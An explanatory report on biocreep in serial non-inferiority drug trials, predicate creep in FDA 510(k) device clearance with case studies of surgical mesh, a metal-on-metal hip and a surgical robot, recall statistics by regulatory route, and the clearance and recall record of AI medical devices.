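Biocreep was rare when each drug worked equally well in every trial, partly because the statistical test counted uncertainty about the comparator against the new drug. Everson-Stewart and Emerson illustrate this with two lung cancer drugs. In an earlier trial, patients without docetaxel died at an estimated 1.78 times the rate of patients taking it, but the true figure could plausibly have been from 1.14 to 2.86. The half-benefit rule allowed pemetrexed to be somewhat worse than docetaxel, but docetaxel's benefit was so uncertain that pemetrexed would have had to do very slightly better in the trial to pass. Uncertainty builds up along a chain, so this safeguard gets stricter as the chain gets longer.

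The standard drug could improve as well as worsen over a simulated chain of trials. In one typical setting, the median standard drug after 11 trials was exactly as good as the first, and about as many chains ended with a worse standard as with a better one. In this setting, a new drug became the standard only if its estimated effect was larger than the old standard's.

The results were much worse when a drug's effect changed between trials. Patients who do well on an existing drug may stop volunteering for research, so later trials include more people whom no drug of that type helps. In such a trial, a good drug and a useless one look alike. Larger trials helped less than when effects were constant. Chains were also more likely to end badly when the first trial had overestimated the first drug, because every later estimate depended on it.

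Poorly run trials have a similar effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if just 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly finding a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups look more alike, which counts as success in this kind of trial.

How serious biocreep looks also depends on what counts as failure. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a drug as a failure if it did almost nothing or caused harm. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) considers cases such as pneumonia, where an antibiotic meaningfully weaker than the best available would be harmful. In those cases the risk of biocreep may be great even if the standard drug's effect stays constant. The paper recommends always using the best available treatment as the comparator.

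The evidence from real drugs is fairly reassuring. *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 175 applications for new drugs. The FDA had approved 18 of them based on non-inferiority trials, most often with a margin of 10%. Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* reported GAO's conclusion that the FDA had minimized the potential for biocreep. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely use the original comparator unless the newer drug proved superior, which is close to the fixed comparator in the example above.

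Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, found that new treatments in registered trials were on average slightly better than the standard ones, so they saw no imminent decline. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to calculate how well such trials would screen out worse treatments. If 69% of the treatments entering the trials were worse than the standard, about 52% of those that passed would still be worse. The 69% is an assumption, and the results of the registered trials suggest that it may be too high. Together, the two studies suggest that the quality of the new treatments has limited biocreep more than the strictness of the test has.

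Device law lacks several of the protections that keep biocreep small. A manufacturer can choose any eligible predicate, even if a better device is on the market, and a long chain of earlier comparisons does not automatically raise the standard of evidence for the next device.

### From a drug screen to a cancer test

Hines and colleagues illustrated predicate creep with three diagnostic products. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, which tests for illicit drugs. In 2005 it cleared BioPlex 2200, software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders by comparing a patient's antibody results with a database of results from people with those disorders. BioPlex's manufacturer used the drug test as its predicate. In 2008 the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, with BioPlex as its predicate. Pathwork measures gene activity in a tumor of unknown origin and compares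 the pattern with those of 15 common tumors.

The disease, the chemistry and the medical decision all changed within two steps. The three products shared only the use of a computer program to compare a sample with a database. They look alike when described that broadly, much as Cytori's devices looked like their predicates when the company described both as deriving cells from tissue.

This is drift in kind, so the bound does not apply to it. A drug screen's accuracy is no evidence about whether another test can tell a lung tumor from a colon tumor. Good evidence for Pathwork would have to come from testing it on tumors, so the predicate only gives the manufacturer a legal route to the market. Hines and colleagues did not report that the test had harmed anyone, and they chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses in the process, not to measure how common those weaknesses were.

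### Surgical mesh

Surgeons use mesh to support weakened tissue, as in hernia repair. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, started with the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. They looked up each mesh's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on as far back as the FDA's website allowed. This gave them a network of 477 devices.

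The average chain was about seven generations long, and the typical new mesh had 33 ancestors. Nearly all the devices descended from six meshes sold before 1976, including Mersilene Mesh, with 183 descendants, and Prolene, with 120. If each of seven generations had added half a percentage point to a 2% complication rate, the rate would have reached 5.5%. Nobody can check whether anything like that happened, because the necessary data are missing.

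Zargar and Carr looked for public evidence on 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. The FDA's website had no information on the safety or effectiveness of the two from before 1976, and six others had no summary available. The manufacturers of the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave few details and presented no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence the later comparisons were based on.

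The network shows how quickly a flaw could spread. Manufacturers had recalled three of the older meshes, after three to five years on sale, for flaws in design or materials that caused serious, irreversible harm. The predicates of the new meshes had entered the market, on average, only about four and a half years before them, so a manufacturer could easily cite a mesh before its problems became known. The three recalled meshes had 24, 13 and 10 descendants, and 12 of the 74 recent meshes with traceable predicates descended from at least one of them.

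Those 12 were not necessarily dangerous. Zargar and Carr traced claims of equivalence, so their network does not show what changed in the design at each step or whether a descendant kept the flaw. In a network this dense, a sound device can easily have a recalled ancestor. This evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that the 510(k) framework should end. But their narrower proposal, that the FDA publish each device's full ancestry, would help manufacturers and reviewers identify which descendants need checking.

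Mesh also served as the predicate for a knee implant, ReGen's Menaflex, which replaced damaged cartilage. A randomized trial found no benefit on any of its three main clinical measures. ReGen then sought clearance by comparing Menaflex with surgical meshes, including ones for hernias, although an FDA reviewer noted that none of those meshes went into a weight-bearing joint. The FDA refused twice before clearing the implant in 2008, and criticized its own handling of the case the following year. Most of the change came in a single step, from soft-tissue repair to the knee, although critics often cite Menaflex as an example of predicate creep. The reviewer's objection shows that the problem was visible from the immediate predicates alone.

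### The metal-on-metal hip

The best-known chain of predicates that ended in harm led to DePuy's ASR XL hip implant. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traces the implant's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the cup that fits into the pelvis.

The hip implant combined a particular surface, a metal-on-metal joint and a larger ball than its predicates had. Each feature resembled something in an earlier hip, but no earlier hip had all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Ardaugh and colleagues called this a split predicate.

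In July 2008 the FDA cleared a much smaller change, a version of the ASR XL with cups 64 to 70 millimeters across and balls to match. Innolitics' *K080991* (2008), a summary of the clearance, describes this version as an extension of ASR systems that the FDA had already cleared. DePuy provided no clinical data and relied on similarities in design and materials. But in 2007 Australia's joint replacement registry had reported high rates of repeat surgery for ASR hips, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. Comparing the new version with the previous one could not reveal this problem, because the previous one had it too.

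By 2010, the registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with an ASR XL had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The metal surfaces shed tiny particles as they wore, which caused pain and could inflame the tissue around the joint. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", a year before the worldwide recall.

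This case fits the drift bound less well than it first appears, because the ASR XL may have been no worse than the hips at the start of its chain. Those were three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had abandoned all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips, according to Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS. *Revision Arthroplasty for Bilateral McKee-Farrar Hip Prostheses 48 Years Following Implantation* (Sharma, Bindumadhavan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the McKee-Farrar tended to come loose early and lost favor as hips with a metal ball in a plastic cup became available.

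A fixed first comparator would not have helped in that situation, because the first comparator was a bad hip. The 2015 simulation study's advice to compare with the best available treatment would have worked better. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because the Australian registry already showed after nine months that the ASR had a higher rate of repeat surgery than all other conventional total hips.

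### The surgical robot

The da Vinci Si, which the FDA cleared in 2009, lets a surgeon operate through robotic arms. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, found 50 devices in its predicate chain, including the Si. To see where the technology changed, they used the product codes that the FDA assigns to groups of devices with the same use and similar technology. The chain contained 15 codes. A new code is only a rough sign of a change in technology, because it can also reflect an administrative decision.

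The oldest device was a 1981 system for destroying tissue with cold. Other branches contained surgical scissors and forceps, instruments that cut with electricity or ultrasound, and a 1993 system for positioning the camera used in keyhole surgery. In 1997 the FDA cleared the Monarch manipulator, made by da Vinci's manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical. One of its predicates was a surgical sponge, because the system came with custom versions of basic surgical tools. The code for computer-controlled surgical instruments first appears in the chain in July 2000. Intuitive added instruments and new versions over the following years, and the Si combined the functions of the different branches in one machine.

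Lefkovich and Rothenberg distinguish "step" devices, which make a small change, from "leap" devices, which combine many earlier changes into something much more complex. A company could in theory get a step device cleared only to use it as a predicate, with no plan to sell it. They raise this possibility but do not show that Intuitive did it. Most of the leap devices they found relied on several predicates and did not need a split one, so the FDA's rule against split predicates would not have stopped them.

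The robot differed from its ancestors at least as much as the hip did, but without a comparable disaster. Lefkovich and Rothenberg note that the da Vinci stayed on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, although their table lists many less serious recalls. They did not test whether the accumulated changes had made surgery more dangerous. The robot's history shows that a large change over a chain of predicates is not proof of harm, and that a device can end up very different from its ancestors because manufacturers have added useful features.

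### Is the bound too pessimistic?

The bound of n × d is a worst case, because it assumes that every device uses up its whole margin in the harmful direction. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the complication rate by half a point, the chance of ten rises in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Ignoring that a rate cannot fall below zero, the rate would typically drift about 1.6 points in either direction after ten generations, compared with 5 points upward in the worst case.

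Manufacturers usually want their devices to work better, and a company that harms patients risks lawsuits and lost sales, so there is some pressure for changes to be improvements. Lefkovich and Rothenberg argue that some creep is necessary, since a rule that permitted only identical devices would prevent all innovation. They consider small changes mostly harmless and often beneficial. But the pressure to avoid harm is weakest when the harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the device, and a review before sale is likely to miss these same harms.

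Improvements also do not raise the legal standard for the next device. In the earlier example, the fourth device could have a complication rate of 4%. Even if the fifth cut the rate to 1%, the manufacturer of the sixth could still name the fourth as its predicate, and a margin of half a percentage point would allow a rate of 4.5%. Surgeons might refuse to use the sixth device, but only if they knew the rates. In the drug simulations, by contrast, a better drug usually became the standard that later drugs had to match.

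FDA reviewers can also ask for data at every step, which is a stronger reply than the appeal to averages. Laboratory tests can catch many faults without a trial of thousands of patients. The most useful data compare the device with a fixed standard, as when a manufacturer checks a blood glucose meter against an accurate laboratory instrument. Reviewers can then see the total drift as well as the difference from the latest predicate. A test that only shows that the new device performs like its predicate does not reveal the total drift.

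In practice, the data have often been limited. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite Liebeskind and colleagues, who studied the ancestry of surgical robots and found clinical data for only 7.3% of the clearances and no supporting data for 27.9%. Those figures come from public records, and FDA reviewers may have seen more data.

Requiring a clinical trial at every step would remove most of the advantage of comparison. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest a compromise in which the FDA maps each chain and requires more evidence, such as a small clinical trial, where a device differs sharply from its closest predicate. That would help with jumps like the da Vinci's, but less with a long series of changes that are each too small to stand out. For those, someone would have to periodically compare the newest device with a fixed standard. *A victim of its own progress* proposes something similar for migraine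 drugs, where researchers would set each margin partly from the comparator's original placebo trials, so that they don't judge a new drug only against the last one.

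## What recalls show about devices cleared by comparison

The hip and mesh cases show how a flawed device can lead to others, but a few cases can't show how often this happens. Recall data cover the whole market, and researchers have used them to study whether cleared devices fail more often than devices with premarket approval, and whether a device is more likely to fail if its predicate did. The evidence is clearer on the second question.

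### What a recall measures

Some recalls involve serious danger to patients and others involve almost none. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. In 2025 a manufacturer recalled two units of a laser because the console lacked a required DANGER symbol. In 2019 Allergan recalled about 4 million tissue expanders because of a link between their textured surface and a rare lymphoma. A study that counts recalled devices counts each of these recalls once.

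A recall's class is a useful but imperfect guide to how much harm a device did. DePuy's ASR hip had only a Class II recall. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, judged that the hip did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall that the FDA had cleared in the same year. Some harmful devices are never recalled. For example, Bayer stopped selling Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, without recalling it.

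A recall also depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. Doctors are more likely to find faults in a device they use often or study closely, so a low recall rate can mean that a device is safe or that few people are checking.

### The base-rate problem

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) looked up how each device on the FDA's list of its most serious recalls from 2005 through 2009 had reached the market. Of the 113 recalls, 80 (71%) were of devices with 510(k) clearance and 21 (19%) of devices with premarket approval, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The other 12 were mostly exempt or counterfeit products.

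The 71% figure is a poor measure of how risky a cleared device is, because it also depends on how many cleared devices there are. Dubin and colleagues found that the FDA cleared 28,246 devices from 2008 through 2017 and gave original premarket approval to 310, so about 99% of these devices took the 510(k) route. If the route made no difference, 510(k) devices would also account for about 99% of the two routes' serious recalls. In Zuckerman's sample they accounted for 79% (80 of 101). The two studies cover different years, but premarket approvals were about 1% of the total throughout the later period, so devices with premarket approval were almost certainly overrepresented among the serious recalls.

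The same check is less reassuring within the 510(k) group, where devices in Class III, the highest-risk class, were overrepresented among recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 13 of the 80 recalled devices cleared through 510(k) (16%) were in Class III. Maisel's analysis of 48,402 clearances for the Institute of Medicine, *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), found that less than 2% were for Class III devices. This supports the Institute of Medicine's concern about high-risk devices that were still taking the easier route. It does not show that premarket approval would have prevented the recalls, because high-risk devices that go through premarket approval often have serious recalls too.

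### Recall rates by route

A fairer comparison divides the number of recalls by the number of devices. Researchers who have done this have reached contradictory results.

*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* reports a study by Day and colleagues of the 20 companies responsible for most recalls. From 2002 to 2012, recalls equaled 17.8% of these companies' 510(k) devices but only 1.6% of their devices with premarket approval. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, a 2011 Institute of Medicine workshop report, describes a study of Class I recalls by Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, over the same five years as Zuckerman's. Hall divided the recalls by the number of submissions, found low rates for both routes, and concluded that the FDA had an excellent safety record. Dubin and colleagues followed devices from 2008 through 2017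 until the end of 2019 and found a much higher recall rate after premarket approval than after 510(k) clearance.

| Study | What it counted | 510(k) | Premarket approval | Premarket approvals in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and colleagues | All recalls, 20 companies | 17.8% | 1.6% | 7,789 |
| Hall | Class I recalls | 0.45% | 0.29% | About 5,500 (implied by his rate) |
| Dubin and colleagues | Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% | 310 |
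| Dubin and colleagues | Devices with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% | 310 |

The last column probably explains most of the disagreement. After a device has premarket approval, its manufacturer can file supplements to change the design, label or approved uses. The FDA treats these as modifications of the original device, so Dubin and colleagues counted only the originals. They suspect that earlier researchers counted each supplement as another device, which would divide the same number of recalls by many more approvals.

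Both ways of counting can skew the comparison. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, which counts as a new device. A similar change after premarket approval needs only a supplement, and the FDA's database lists any resulting recall under the original approval. Recalls of many versions can therefore count against one approved device. Dubin and colleagues cite research that found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device. If each of their 310 approved devices had 6.5 supplements and every supplement counted as a separate device, the share with any recall would fall from 27.1% to about 3.6%, and the share with a Class I recall from 5.2% to about 0.7%. This adjustment is too large, because some supplements only change a label, but it is enough to reverse the two pathways' ranking for recalls of any class.

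Supplements also give the stricter route its own version of predicate creep. MedTech Dive reported on research in which 99% of the supplements studied had no clinical data.

Even agreed recall rates would not show which kind of review works better, because the FDA sends the most dangerous devices to premarket approval. Intensive care units similarly have higher death rates than other wards because they take the sickest patients. Devices with premarket approval also get more follow-up studies, which can uncover faults that would go unnoticed in other devices.

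Recall rates differ widely by type of device even when the legal test is the same. Dhawan and colleagues compared 3,194 plastic surgery devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 through 2023 with 45,182 other cleared devices. Manufacturers had recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of the others. The study had no recall dates for the second group, but median follow-up was similar, at 9.4 and 9.8 years, so time on the market is unlikely to explain the gap. Within plastic surgery, the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and other energy devices to 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, though only 41 devices were in that last group. In Dubin and colleagues' data, the rate for cleared devices was about six times as high in radiology (16.1%) as in physical medicine (2.6%). The difference between legal pathways was smaller, with a rate after premarket approval about two and a half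 times the rate after clearance.

Evidence about the device itself doesn't prevent recalls either. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices that received premarket approval from 2014 through 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had had a serious recall and 10.4% a Class I recall (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*). The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main clinical studies had followed patients for a median of six to nine months. Most features of the devices and their studies did not predict recalls, but Class I recalls were less common for devices whose main study had a concurrent control group (6.3%) than for those tested without any controls (33.3%). This is weak evidence that better trials help, because only 20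 devices had Class I recalls and the study made many comparisons.

Under a newer program, the FDA designates some devices as "breakthrough", for instance because they use breakthrough technology or have no alternative on the market. In 2024 more than half of the breakthrough devices that reached the market did so through 510(k) clearance, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026), so the FDA had also found them substantially equivalent to something already on sale. By mid-2025, 17 of the 160 breakthrough devices on the market had been recalled. That is close to the rate for cleared devices in general, but many of the breakthrough devices were new and had had less time to fail.

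### Faults that a predicate can pass on

A new device that copies its predicate's design can inherit a design fault, but not a manufacturing fault such as a contaminated batch or a hole in a sterile package. The same failure can have either cause. In an example from the FDA, the tip of a heart catheter could break because of a change in the factory or because of the material the designers chose.

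Maisel found that manufacturing problems caused 28.8% of 510(k) recalls from 2003 to 2009 and design problems caused 28.4%. Most of the rest involved faulty materials and components or badly managed changes. Hall attributed about 48% of Class I recalls, the most serious kind, for 510(k) devices to problems that review before sale is supposed to catch, mainly faults in design, software or instructions. By Hall's count, then, the other half or so had causes that a device could not have inherited from its predicate. For devices with premarket approval, 43% of Class I recalls were due to problems that review should catch.

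The other half is an upper limit on inherited faults, because a design fault can also be new. If a manufacturer adds a badly designed battery to a copy of a sound device, the fault comes from the change rather than the predicate, and the reviewers failed to catch it. Neither Maisel nor Hall checked whether each fault was also in the predicate. Design faults are also common in devices that have no predicate, since Mooghali and colleagues attributed 71.7% of the recalls in their sample to causes present before approval.

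Hall concluded that more clinical trials would prevent few Class I recalls, because only about 7% of the recalls involved clinical risks that nobody had identified. He had more confidence in laboratory tests and design controls. His conclusion is reasonable for failures such as a pump that stops or a part that breaks. But recalls are a poor way to find harms that only a trial would reveal, such as a small rise in the rate of a common complication.

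Manufacturing recalls are still relevant to the choice between routes, even though they provide no evidence about predicates. Premarket approval includes inspections, which may catch some problems in the factory before the device goes on sale.

### Devices with recalled predicates

Two studies in the same issue of *JAMA* tested whether problems with a predicate predict problems with the new device. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) started with the 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall from 2017 through 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Among all 156, the share could be anywhere from 36% to 54%, depending on how many of the other 29 devices also had such a predicate.

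Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices. Of those 104 predicates, 50 (48.1%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. The percentage is a share of the predicates, so it does not mean that nearly half of the descendants had a serious recall.

On their own, these percentages have the same weakness as Zuckerman's 71%, because the researchers began with recalled devices. If 44% of all cleared devices had a predicate with a Class I recall, finding 44% among the recalled ones would not show that such predicates were linked to recalls. But Kadakia and colleagues also compared the recalled devices with matched controls, which is much more informative. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 3.6 to 11.4 times, but even the low end is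 a large difference.

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, started from cleared devices rather than recalled ones. They used software to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 through 2018. Of these devices, 11.4% had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Only 6.1% had cited predicates with any ongoing recalls. When the predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, the new device's chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than when they had none. But only about 280 devices had cited predicates with that many ongoing recalls, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

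Inherited design faults could explain these results, but so could other things that a device and its predicate often share. Both may be of an inherently risky type, and they may come from the same company or even the same factory. Manufacturers can use a shorter application, the Special 510(k), to modify their own devices. In Maisel's data, these applications accounted for 34% of recalled devices and 22% of the others. Maisel also notes that a company may expand a recall to other products with the same potential defect, so one discovery can lead to recalls of both a device and its predicate. Matching can remove some of these influences, but it can't show that a particular flaw passed from one device to the next.

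The association is useful to a reviewer even without a proven cause. A serious recall of the predicate is a good reason to ask for more evidence about the new device, whether the risk comes from the design or the manufacturer.

Everhart and colleagues also found slightly fewer recalls among devices with older predicates. Even when a device cited several predicates, the newest was on average only 3.6 years old. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the researchers suggested that problems with newer predicates may not yet have been discovered. Maisel's figures make this plausible. About 3.5% of the devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 through 2009 were recalled within two years and 8.5% within six, so more than half of the six-year total came after the second year.

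Devices that cited more predicates also had more recalls. One possible reason is that unusual combinations of parts fail in unexpected ways. A simpler one is that, as Maisel points out, an application with many predicates often covers many products, any of which could lead to a recall.

### Why a recalled device can still be a predicate

A recall, even a Class I recall, rarely disqualifies a device as a predicate, because the law requires action by the FDA or a court, and manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. The FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). The agency has forced a device recall only four times, most recently in 1992, as CSPI reported in *The FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous medical devices*.

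This is partly reasonable, because a torn package or a missing label is no reason to reject a design, and a manufacturer may have fixed the fault that led to the recall. A rule against all recalled predicates would exclude many sound ones. But current law also lets manufacturers cite a predicate whose design is known to be dangerous. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's coauthors, told Medical Xpress that Congress would have to act to close this loophole.

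In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, which recommends choosing a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established test methods and that has performed safely since. It also recommends that manufacturers search the FDA's databases for injuries, malfunctions and safety warnings, and avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems in their design or use, or with a design-related recall. The recall recommendation is narrower than a ban on all recalled predicates because it covers only design faults, which a new device could inherit.

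If every available predicate has a known problem, the FDA asks the manufacturer, in the draft, to explain how the new device deals with it. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, might have to show how it avoided the battery failures of earlier pumps. The FDA also wants manufacturers to summarize in a public document how they chose their predicate, which would make poor choices easier to spot.

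The draft replaced the FDA's 2018 idea of publicizing devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, which was meant to push manufacturers toward newer ones. After public comments, the FDA accepted that an older implant may have a long safety record, while a recent software device may have better security. Everhart and colleagues' results also suggest that pushing every manufacturer toward newer predicates would have been a mistake.

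Even if finalized, the guidance would not be binding, so a manufacturer could still cite a predicate with a design-related recall. It also would not help with faults that nobody had discovered when the manufacturer chose the predicate.

The FDA has not treated the guidance as urgent. For fiscal year 2026, it put the document on its "Under Construction" list, below the two lists of guidance it planned to publish that year. Its web page for the guidance marks it as a draft and "not for implementation". The agency aims to finalize, withdraw or otherwise act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. For this draft, the three years end in December 2026.

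## AI medical devices cleared against non-AI devices

Under US device law, a manufacturer can get 510(k) clearance for AI software by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device without AI.

### How AI passes the equivalence test

According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a guidance document for manufacturers, an AI device can be equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use if it does not introduce different questions of safety and effectiveness and meets the other legal requirements. The FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported that finalizing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The delay matters little for this rule because it applies the existing legal test, which the FDA had already been using to clear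 AI devices for years.

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, a new version of a program for processing CT scans. The old version separated bone from other tissue with conventional image processing, and the new one used deep learning, a form of AI that learns from examples. Reviewers would ask the same question about both versions, how accurately they outline the bone, so the AI version can go on to the last step of the test, where the manufacturer has to answer that question with data. An artificial hip with unusual wear passes the "different questions" step for the same reason.

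Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7%) came through 510(k) clearance, 20 through De Novo review and three through premarket approval. The paper cites earlier research in which a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance traced back to non-AI devices. The number of authorized AI devices has more than doubled since July 2023, to over 1,500 by about September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. More than three-quarters are for radiology.

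Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning. Congress wrote the 1976 law for physical objects, and Kim thinks the FDA stretched it once to cover software, which consists of instructions, and again to cover AI models, which consist of statistical relationships. In *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*, the radiologist Hugh Harvey (2023) makes a more practical version of the argument. He points out that two models trained on different data will differ in their internal structure, accuracy and hidden biases, so nobody can establish that they are alike by comparing their designs.

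Harvey is right about designs, but reviewers can also compare performance. If two programs outline the same bones equally well on a large and varied set of scans, it may not matter that one learned the task and a programmer wrote the other. The reliability of this comparison depends on the quality of the test set.

### Questions the older device cannot answer

A conventional program usually measures a bone the same way at every hospital, but an AI model may not, because it can learn features of the scanners, patients and record-keeping at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

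Wu and colleagues trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from each of three American institutions, then tested them at the other two. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland scored about 0.84 on other NIH patients but 0.65 at a Boston hospital. Retraining it on 5,000 Boston images raised its Boston score to 0.88 but lowered its NIH score to 0.69.

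These were research models, and the retraining method was simple. A manufacturer could mix old and new images to limit the loss. But the experiment shows why a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of a good result at another, and why an update that helps some patients can harm others.

The FDA has traditionally required a new submission for updates. Wu and colleagues found 416 distinct AI devices in the FDA's records up to mid-2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them at least once, but reported retraining only six on new data. The most common change, made to 55 devices, was adding a new task for the software. Freezing a model prevents bad updates, but it also prevents manufacturers from adapting the model as patients and equipment change.

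The FDA now also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission and can then make them without a new one. The agency finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions also gives manufacturers the option of submitting a plan for monitoring performance after sale, as FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* notes.

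Changes around the software can matter as much as changes to the software itself. Kim recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed patients in the 1980s. Its manufacturer had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one. The software had a good record on the earlier machine because physical safety locks kept its errors from hurting anyone. The Therac-25 lacked those locks and relied on software instead.

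A device's performance also depends on the clinicians who use it. Wu and colleagues point to an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms, which improved detection in clinical evaluations. Later studies found limited benefit for women, partly because clinicians had changed how they used the software and clinics had moved from film to digital images. Testing the software alone cannot detect the effect of clinicians' behavior, and the record of a non-AI predicate can do so only if doctors trusted the older device to the same degree.

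### The evidence behind the clearances

There is little public evidence on these questions. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's summaries for 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024. Of these summaries, 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study, 218 stated that there was none, and 180 did not mention the subject. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomized trials, 41 were other prospective studies, 193 used existing records, and 259 had no design given in the summary. Only 145 of the studies reported results by sex and 117 by age, so a hospital whose patients differ from the study's would often have no way to judge how the device will perform.

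Evidence on patient outcomes is rarer still. Lin and colleagues found such outcomes in the summaries of three of their 691 devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, extended the search to December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, three of which used an outcome such as death, serious illness or ability to function as their main measure.

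Three is probably an undercount. Abulibdeh and colleagues mainly found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which would miss many that hospitals or universities ran after clearance. The FDA may also have seen data that the summaries leave out. Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. A program that measures the volume of a brain region can be useful if it measures accurately, and a trial large enough to detect an effect on survival would be out of proportion. The lack of outcome trials is more serious for software that tells a doctor which patient to treat first or whether to order a biopsy, because its value depends on what the doctor does next.

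Reporting has improved in some ways. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of devices cleared since 2021 had an assessment of demographic bias, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. But the share that reported the results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

### Recalls of AI devices

If weak evidence before sale lets bad devices through, devices without clinical studies should have more recalls. Two studies have tested this.

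Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Both figures adjust for the device's specialty and whether the FDA cleared it before 2020.

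The recalls also came early, with 43% in the first year after clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. But an estimated 3.4% of AI devices had at least one recall after one year and 8.2% after five, which is close to what Maisel found for cleared devices in general after two and six years. AI devices seem to be recalled about as often as other devices, but earlier.

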